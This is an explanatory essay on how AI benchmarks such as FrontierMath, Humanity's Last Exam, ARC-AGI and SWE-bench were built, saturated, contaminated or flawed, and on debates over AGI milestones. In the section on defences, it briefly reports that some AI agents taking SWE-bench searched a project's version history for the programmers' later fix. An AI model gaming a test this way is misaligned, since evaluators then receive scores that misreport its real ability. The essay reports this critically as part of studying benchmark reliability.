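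OpenAI could have prepared Astra in the same way, and no Witness score for it seems to be public. Targeted practice alone probably doesn't explain nearly perfect play on 55 private games that the designers made unlike the public ones. The most likely explanation is that Astra really did get much better at learning small, rule-bound worlds, with practice on similar ones contributing an unknown amount. The result is much weaker evidence about learning a job, where the rules change and nobody has defined what counts as success.

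As of late 2026, ARC Prize does not appear to have released a fourth version of ARC-AGI. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Few ordinary people could do either, so these tests would depart from the standard Chollet set in December 2024. He wrote that AGI will be here once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Nobody has shown that it is impossible to create such puzzles, and physical tasks of this kind, such as folding laundry, are still easy to find.

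## How quickly were the exams built to stay hard approached?

ARC-AGI's designers looked for puzzles that most people can solve and machines cannot. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath instead use questions that hardly anyone can answer. The first covers more than a hundred subjects, most of them academic, and the second covers most branches of modern mathematics. Their designers wanted exams that would still distinguish between the best AI systems after those systems were scoring near the maximum on older exams.

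On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months. On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% to a reported 61.4% in about twenty months. Filtered questions and wrong answer keys distort these figures, but they don't explain most of the progress.

### Writing Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released the exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for it, competing for $500,000 in prizes. One question is about how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Every question has a short or multiple-choice answer that software can mark.

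Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first had to try their questions on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements, and the organisers and a second group of reviewers chose the final set. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

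The first release had 3,000 questions. The organisers then paid people to report errors, asked students to work through a sample, and removed questions that were easy to look up. That left 2,500, on which OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% and GPT-4o scored 2.7%. The 13.4% is o3-mini's score on the text questions alone, because it could not read images. That score is the right baseline for the 61.4%, although leaving out the image questions made little difference to o1, which scored 7.8% on the text-only subset.

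Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. That July, xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% on the text questions using web search and code execution. Without tools, the best published scores at the end of the year were about 40%. The forecast did not specify whether tools were allowed, so it was right if they were and somewhat too optimistic if they were not.

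They said a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show that AI could do research on its own or was AGI.

### Why a filtered exam starts low

Phan and colleagues say the low early scores were partly by design. Suppose a model takes 1,000 candidate questions. It always answers 400 correctly, gets another 200 right half the time, and never gets the other 400 right, so it scores about 50%. If the examiners then keep only the questions it missed and test it again, it will score about 10%.

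| How often the model is right | Candidates | Kept | Right on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Never | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **500** | **50 (10%)** |

The same model now scores 10% instead of 50%, though its ability hasn't changed.

A second model could also score 50% on the original 1,000 questions but have different strengths. It might always get right 100 of the questions that the first model always misses, and always miss 100 that the first always gets right. It would then score 30% on the filtered exam, because it would get those 100 questions plus half of the 100 uncertain ones. Someone who saw only the two models' scores on the filtered exam would think the second was three times as good.

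Part of the later rise on Humanity's Last Exam could therefore come from testing models other than those used to filter the questions, though that part is probably small. DeepSeek-R1 was about as capable as o1 in early 2025, but the organisers had filtered questions with o1 and not R1. If being different from the filter models helped a lot, R1 should have scored much higher than o1 on the text questions, but it got 8.5% to o1's 7.8%. Phan and colleagues warn that small differences near zero mean little, because models sometimes guess right.

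### FrontierMath and its fourth tier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. The core set had about 300 problems in three tiers, from difficult undergraduate mathematics to questions a doctoral student might explore. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

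A program marks the answers, which are usually exact numbers or formulas. The designers tried to make the answers impossible to guess, but a model can sometimes find the right one without working out why it is correct. Suppose the problem is to count the objects of a certain kind at size 100. A model could write a program to count them at small sizes, get 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42, recognise a well-known sequence and use its formula for size 100. A mathematician would still have to prove that the pattern continues.

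The best models solved less than 2% of the problems at launch. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, thought the hardest ones might remain beyond AI for several years. A later contributor writes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that people expected machines to stay below 5%.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch tested the version released in April 2025 and got about 10%, on a larger set of problems and probably with less computing power. The announcement also drew attention to a conflict of interest. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see nearly all the problems and solutions. OpenAI and Epoch responded that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on this material, and that Epoch was holding back 50 problems for independent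 tests.

Someone who had contributed problems to FrontierMath, commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, agreed with an earlier remark that even a score of 60% would be hard to interpret. The commenter thought the answers to some problems were much easier to guess than others, because not all contributors had taken equal care to prevent guessing.

Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each condensed a short research project into a problem with a checkable answer. Epoch said that some of the problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026). Tier 4 had some filtering too, since mathematicians at a meeting in Berkeley could earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve, according to Scientific American.

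| Date | System | Questions | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | Original | About 5% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | Original | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The January result, from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, is 15 solved out of the 48 problems that Epoch had not published. The system in the May row solved 23 of the same 48, but it was a group of AI agents running without the limit on computing that Epoch normally sets. The June figure comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

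OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to missing one of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected set. Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. OpenAI's access to some of the problems doesn't explain how quickly scores on the tier rose, since Anthropic had no such access and its Claude Fable 5 scored about 90%.

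### Wrong answers in the answer keys

The jump from 48% in May to 88% in June came partly from repairs to the exam. At launch, Epoch AI had rechecked a random sample of problems and estimated that 1 in 20 contained an error. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Burnham, 2025) used 10% as a cautious estimate, but the true figure was far higher.

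OpenAI found more errors than expected in FrontierMath while testing its models, according to Sina. Epoch then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, and by May the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians checked the problems one by one. The results, published on 12 June 2026, showed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43.

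Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, 19 had errors. If an error always made it impossible to get credit, as few as 29 of the 48 unpublished problems were solvable for credit, and the highest possible score might have been only 60%. The 23 problems solved in May would then be 79% of what was achievable. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected set in June, so AI may have been closer to mastering Tier 4 that spring than the published scores suggested.

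However, 60% was probably not a strict limit. Burnham found in October 2025 that models had collectively solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once. If none of the flawed 42% could be solved, models would have solved almost every sound problem, which is hard to believe when the best model was averaging about 25%. Some flawed problems must have had answers that a model could still match, perhaps by making the same mistake as the problem's author.

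The answer key to Humanity's Last Exam has similar problems. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific papers, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that about half the answers had support and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that had existed only as a few short-lived atoms and would probably be a solid at room temperature.

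FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models fail. A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the filter keeps both kinds of question. Suppose only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and the models "failed" all of them. Those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 sent to reviewers, who were allowed to skip slow checks.

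In the final round of the organisers' own audits, experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers in a sample from the whole exam. For biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Some of those experts may have been wrong, since a reviewer can miss an obscure paper that supports the official answer. Roughly, though, a model that always answered correctly would score about 85%, and 61.4% is nearly three quarters of that. A score well above 85% would suggest that a model had learned some of the exam's wrong answers.

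### Did mathematical research change too?

At about the same time as AI mastered Tier 4, it also began to solve problems that no person had solved. This suggests that its high exam scores reflected ability outside the exam, unlike high scores on the Winograd schemas.

*About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a separate collection of unsolved problems that Epoch launched in January 2026, with mathematicians' ratings of each problem's importance. The first problem that AI solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had failed several times to prove. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian had rated it "moderately interesting", the sort of result that a standard specialist journal would publish.

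A more important result came by June, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart, and the model found a better arrangement than the one he believed was essentially the best. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom OpenAI had asked for comment, said no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of this one.

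In August OpenAI announced results on ten more topics, including how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reproduces the announcement. OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The company said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, but one of its researchers said it had also tried other major problems without success.

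To count AI's failures as well as its successes, Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, to choose the most interesting and difficult ones still open. He chose 68, and estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five comparable problems. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

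The model that scored 97.6% on Tier 4 scored 3% on these problems. The gap is not surprising, because an exam problem has a known answer that a person can reach in a few weeks, whereas an open conjecture might be false or need ideas that nobody has had. The Erdős test also requires a complete proof, so numerical shortcuts aren't enough, and writing the proof in Lean adds work. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that mathematicians could cite.

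The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* questions whether such discoveries show that models are improving. A mathematician got the publicly available GPT-5.5 Pro to reproduce the disproof, so perhaps the older model could have found it if someone had asked. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable reproduced one of the ten August results. This evidence is weaker because a proof is easier to find once it is known to exist, but the objection still has some merit. If it is right, Tier 4 scores reflected an ability that models had before anyone applied it to the right open problems.

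Epoch's test is better evidence of improvement because all five models were given the same problems under the same limits. Two successes against none in a single run could be luck, but Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four attempts at it.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch does not count these solutions towards any model's score because they did not follow its rules. OpenAI has also claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* treats this claim as established, but the prize requires publication and a two-year wait for mathematicians to accept the proof.

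These results make it hard to dismiss Tier 4 as a test of exam technique. They are also strong evidence that AI can now contribute to research mathematics, though not that it can do everything a mathematician does. In September Epoch added a "human + AI" label to its collection of open problems because people were solving some of them by directing AI step by step. In July it had written that even the most impressive AI results until then applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. Mathematicians have had only weeks to check whether any of the October proofs develops new theory.

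## What happens to a test once developers aim at it?

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of a popular chatbot ranking, quotes both versions.

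A milestone relies on a regular link between passing a test and having the ability the test was meant to reveal. *Targeted optimisation*, which means training, tuning or engineering a system for a particular test or tasks like it, can weaken this link even if nobody cheats.

The person in the earlier example gives a 20% chance to AI reaching general ability within five years. AI would pass the test with probability 0.8 if general ability is that near and 0.2 if it isn't. Suppose developers start aiming at the test. If general ability is near, a pass was already likely, so its probability rises only to 0.9. If general ability is not near, developers can look for narrower ways to pass, and the probability might rise to 0.6.

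| | Before targeting | With targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if general ability is near | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a pass if it is not | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 4 | 1.5 |
| Belief after a pass | 50% | 27% |
| Belief after a failure | 6% | 6% |

A pass now multiplies the odds of 1:4 by only 1.5, which gives 3:8, or about 27%. With these invented numbers, a failure is as informative as before, because its likelihood ratio is one quarter in both columns. If developers try hard to pass a test and still can't, their systems probably lack something.

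Outsiders often don't know how hard a developer aimed at the test. For someone who thinks targeting was as likely as not, averaging the two columns gives chances of 0.85 and 0.4, a ratio of about 2.1, and a belief of 35% after a pass. Learning how the system passed could then raise that belief to 50% or lower it to 27%.

### Contamination

Test questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, because people post and discuss them on websites that models learn from. Developers can search the data for passages that overlap with the test, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and the Winograd schemas, but the search may miss questions that have been translated or reworded.

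Outsiders rarely see the training data, but they can write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, by Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI (2024), did this for GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. They matched the new problems to the old ones by the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. When they mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

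Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned some arithmetic in addition to memorizing some answers.

A strong enough model may learn to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. Zhang and colleagues think this is more likely than another explanation, that the leading companies filtered their data better. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

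Later work with newer questions had similar results. In 2025 Mislav Balunović and colleagues tested models on mathematics competitions soon after the competitions were held. They found strong signs of contamination in scores on a well-known 2024 competition, but the best models also did well on harder competitions from 2025.

Another detection method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which tend to be higher for text it has seen. Zhang and colleagues found that models that gave GSM8k questions a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. The developers of one family of models reported that its training data included a few GSM8k questions, yet it had almost no gap. Another model, Math-Shepherd, had one of the largest gaps but gave the questions a fairly low probability. So memorised questions probably explain only part of the gap.

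### Practice on similar tasks

Math-Shepherd's developers used artificial data about the steps of solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this taught the model how to reason through GSM8k problems without showing it the problems. Developers can also collect practice material that resembles a test, or train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best.

A twin doesn't detect this very well, because practice on similar problems can raise the score on the twin too. Giving the model a different test of the same ability reveals more.

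Singh and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment with Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. Visitors to this website type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The researchers trained three copies of a small model for the same length of time, each with a different share of Arena data in its training material. They then tested the copies on 500 hard Arena questions, using GPT-4o to judge each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

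| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were highly specific to the Arena. That conclusion may be too strong, because a model could get much better at answering people's questions without learning any more facts for a multiple-choice exam. Questions from another chatbot's users would have been a fairer comparison. Several of the researchers also work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

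### Special harnesses

A developer can also build a harness for the test without changing the model. The hand-built harness that worked so well for Opus 4.6 on one ARC-AGI-3 game did not help on another. Testers can expose this by running a model in several harnesses, or every model in the same one. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed results on a programming test because the organisers had run the current models themselves, in one shared harness, instead of relying on the companies' figures.

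Even a shared harness may suit some models better than others. The Center for AI Safety checked its own setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4, as described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Testers also improve their harnesses over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade in February 2026, so a higher score after that date could reflect a better harness rather than a better model.

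### The best of many attempts

Meta had 27 unreleased versions on the Arena before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, according to Singh and colleagues. If 27 equally good versions of a model each get a rating with a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, by luck alone.

Singh and colleagues tried something similar by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The difference is well within the margin of error, and on the Arena's scale the higher-rated copy should win only about 52% of votes against the other. But a company that could publish only the better result would have moved ahead of four other models without improving its own. Two different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.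 Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their estimates conflict. They give about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as people cast new votes. This is true of bias from luck, since a lucky streak before release doesn't affect later votes. However, a company might pick the version whose style most pleases Arena voters, and new votes will reflect the same preference. The Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. It also said it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that companies could still choose that model for its score and hide the others.

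In one case, Meta listed a different model from the one it released. The Arena said that Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version ranked second. When the Arena added the publicly downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. By September 2025, LMArena had a written policy of listing only generally available models.

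### What went wrong with SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the programming test Willison wrote about, had several of these problems and was also badly marked. Its 2,294 tasks come from real bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects, and 850 of them come from one project, Django. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the programmers fixed it. It then has to change the code to pass hidden tests that the programmers wrote to check their own fix.

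Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Companies quoted their scores on it for the next year and a half. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for changes that the task description leaves out.

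The 82 or so flawed tasks make up about 16% of the set. If the rest are sound and nobody can pass the flawed ones fairly, the highest legitimate score is about 84%, barely above the record. A model can score higher if it has memorized what the programmers did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned that Django had added a certain parameter at around that time. The tests required that parameter, but the task description did not ask for it.

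OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to find out what they remembered. OpenAI reports that all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks, but does not say how many. Gemini produced the corrected line of code from little more than the task's ID, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized the fix. Claude recited some of the project's old code word for word, but models are shown that code during the test anyway.

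OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test. It had a motive, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9%, but Epoch AI also rates the test "Flawed".

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI on which it had found much less memorisation, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Engineers working in groups of five put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

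Some broken tasks make scores too high. For 9.4% of the tasks in the set, the engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass the tests. If models failed all the other broken tasks, the best possible score would be about 75%. The record was higher, so models must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered unfair, either by guessing the unstated requirements or by remembering them. Models very probably became better programmers in those eight months, but we can't tell how much better from the 57-point rise.

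The audit of SWE-bench Verified would have missed most lax tests, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

### Do tests wear out with age?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 language benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and calculated

saturation = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error of the gap

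The result is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are too similar to tell the models apart. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, it was at least 0.7, which the study counts as high.

That count depends on a debatable choice. To stop a few very large benchmarks from distorting the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90% on a 400-question test, its saturation is 0.95 when calculated with 20 questions and 0.38 when calculated with all 400. Using the actual number of questions hardly changes how the benchmarks rank by saturation, but only 18% of them stay in the same category.

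Among benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were highly saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, though the trend was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions were less saturated, as expected if larger samples make small differences between models easier to detect. Older tests could be more saturated because developers gradually learn to beat any fixed test or, equally, because models are getting better at everything, and the study can't separate these explanations.

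### The case that the gains are real

Scores on many benchmarks rise together, which would be surprising if each gain came from practice for one test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes use of this pattern. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each depends on a single number for the model:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model with *C* equal to *D* scores 50%. A single capability number predicts a model's scores fairly well, and models that are good at mathematics are usually good at programming and science questions too. No single number could predict the scores very well if companies excelled only at the tests they had practised for.

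The index is strong evidence that companies are not just gaming one or two tests. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they practise for all the popular tests at once, because it consists largely of popular tests. The pattern also has exceptions. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that the models with higher ARC-AGI scores are not always the ones Arena voters prefer. Voters respond to tone and style as well as ability, so these exceptions count less against the pattern than they seem to.

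New tests often confirm that progress was real even when they lower the scores. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new pictures for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had competed on for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new pictures, but the systems ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old pictures came with slightly larger gains on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder and that the field had not simply adapted to the old test.

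Work aimed at a test can also produce methods with wider uses. Kaiming He and colleagues won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a network whose *residual connections* let information skip some of its layers. Today's language models also rely on residual connections. Simon Kornblith and colleagues later compared 16 image-recognition networks on 12 other image datasets. Networks with higher ImageNet scores nearly always did better on these too, with a correlation of at least 0.96.

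### What would tell the two apart?

People who explain a high score by targeting and people who explain it by general ability should expect different results from further tests.

| Check | If targeting explains most of the gain | If general ability does |
|---|---|---|
| A newly written twin | The score drops, unless the model practised on similar tasks | The score holds up |
| A different test of the same ability | Little improvement | Similar improvement |
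| The model's other benchmark scores | Much lower than the score on the targeted test would suggest | About as good as expected |
| An ordinary harness in place of a special one | A large drop | A small drop |
| Everyday work | Little improvement | Clear improvement |

The leading models of 2024 did well on the twin test for arithmetic, while the Winograd systems of 2019 failed when researchers changed the sentences and removed the special training. In the numerical example, if targeting the original test doesn't help a system pass the twin, passing the twin is as strong as evidence as passing the original used to be, and it raises the belief to 50% again.

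Everyday work is the hardest of these to measure and the most relevant. In 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR judged none of it ready to use, because of missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. Newer models may do much better. The result shows that a test score can overstate a system's usefulness even when no developer aimed at the test, because the test covers only part of the job.

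### Defences and their weaknesses

Keeping questions private gives a test only limited protection. Testers usually have to send the questions to a company to test its models, which is why Zhang and colleagues held back a few extra problems in case GSM1k leaked. Once developers know the format, they can also practise on similar tasks. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though their sample included only four private benchmarks. Fewer outsiders check private questions, so wrong answers can also survive longer, as they did in FrontierMath.

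Fresh questions are harder to memorise, but people tend to ask the same things. In a sample of questions from the Arena, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which gave them a better chance than smaller developers to learn what its users ask. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the format and subjects popular there. Changing the questions also makes scores from different years harder to compare, since the new questions may be easier or harder.

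Interactive tasks such as new games have no list of answers to memorise, but developers can still build thousands of similar games for practice, and the choice of harness has a large effect on scores. Sometimes the test environment also contains the answer. In September 2025 researchers noticed that some AI agents taking SWE-bench had looked through a project's version history, which still contained the programmers' later fix.

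Developers can't aim at a test they have never heard of, so an undisclosed test gives the best protection. But it makes a poor public milestone, because outsiders can't say beforehand what a pass would mean or check afterwards that the test was fair. It also loses much of its protection once the testers publish a result. Zhang and colleagues chose a sensible compromise for GSM1k by promising to release its secret questions by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Testers can also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions in advance, which reveals nothing about them but later lets anyone confirm that they haven't changed.

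## When is revising a milestone justified, and when is it moving the goalposts?

A test's designers have a good reason to replace it if its questions leak or its answer key is wrong. People also abandon tests because a machine has passed and they no longer like what they said a pass would mean. *Goalpost shifting* is raising or replacing a criterion only because a system has met it. People who want to announce AGI can instead lower a criterion or make it vaguer until some system meets it.

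### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI, that each time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" replied that this was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had put it more briefly around 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Researchers now call this the *AI effect*.

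People still move the goalposts. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, mentions hearing many people say that their dog is more intelligent than ChatGPT. A friend of Scientific American's technology writer thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. He is probably right about their first reaction, but ELIZA impressed its first users too, and a first reaction reveals little about what a system can't do.

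The usual defence of revising a milestone is that a pass can show the test was bad. Deep Blue won at chess in a way that Simon and Hofstadter had not expected, and it could do almost nothing else, so chess was a poor proxy for general intelligence. Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples…*, compares this to ordinary science, where researchers need more sensitive instruments and cleverer tests as they learn more. A commenter on *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* adds that fairness to the developers is beside the point, because nobody is giving them a prize. The issue is whether a system is as flexible as a person. Since nobody can say exactly what that flexibility is, people may reasonably keep answering "not yet" while machines lack some significant human ability.

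That argument goes too far if critics can decide after each result which abilities matter. Even if a machine could do 95% of what people can do, critics could still pick from thousands of things it couldn't do.

### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that critics demand more of machines than of people. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They look for strong performance in each of a broad range of fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They think people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it, with no exact line in between.

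Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, lists four things that Chen and colleagues say nobody should require:

| Not required | Why not |
|---|---|
| Perfection | Few people know everything even in their own speciality |
| Universality | No person can do every cognitive task |
| Human likeness | The human brain is only one possible design |
| Superintelligence | People are generally intelligent without it |

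Chen and colleagues would judge machines' intelligence the way we judge other people's, by what they say and do. They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The next is expert achievement, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. They conclude that language models have reached the lower two levels and that we have no good reason to demand the highest.

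The warning about double standards is useful. For example, *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) suggests that chatbots may meet traditional notions of intelligence and asks what about human minds let us invent quantum mechanics. That is a good question about humans as a species, but if inventing quantum mechanics were required to count as intelligent, almost no individual human would qualify.

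The definition of general intelligence causes more trouble. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it biased to require human abilities that involve movement. *Turing cycles* (2026) questions whether "human-level intelligence" is a single thing. If it is several related abilities, the answer to the question in the Daily Nous title is yes in one sense and no in another.

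### Can behaviour settle it?

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) rejects the whole method of judging intelligence by task performance. He takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or language normally follows from this ability but isn't the same thing. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove he has found gold and not pyrite, and Feser thinks a definition based on performing tasks likewise can't distinguish intelligence from mimicry.

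He also argues that we already know the answer, because computers process symbols according to their physical form, without access to their meaning. Better programs therefore only produce better imitations. Similarly, he says, we know the stage magicians Penn and Teller aren't doing real magic, however good the trick, because their methods could never produce it.

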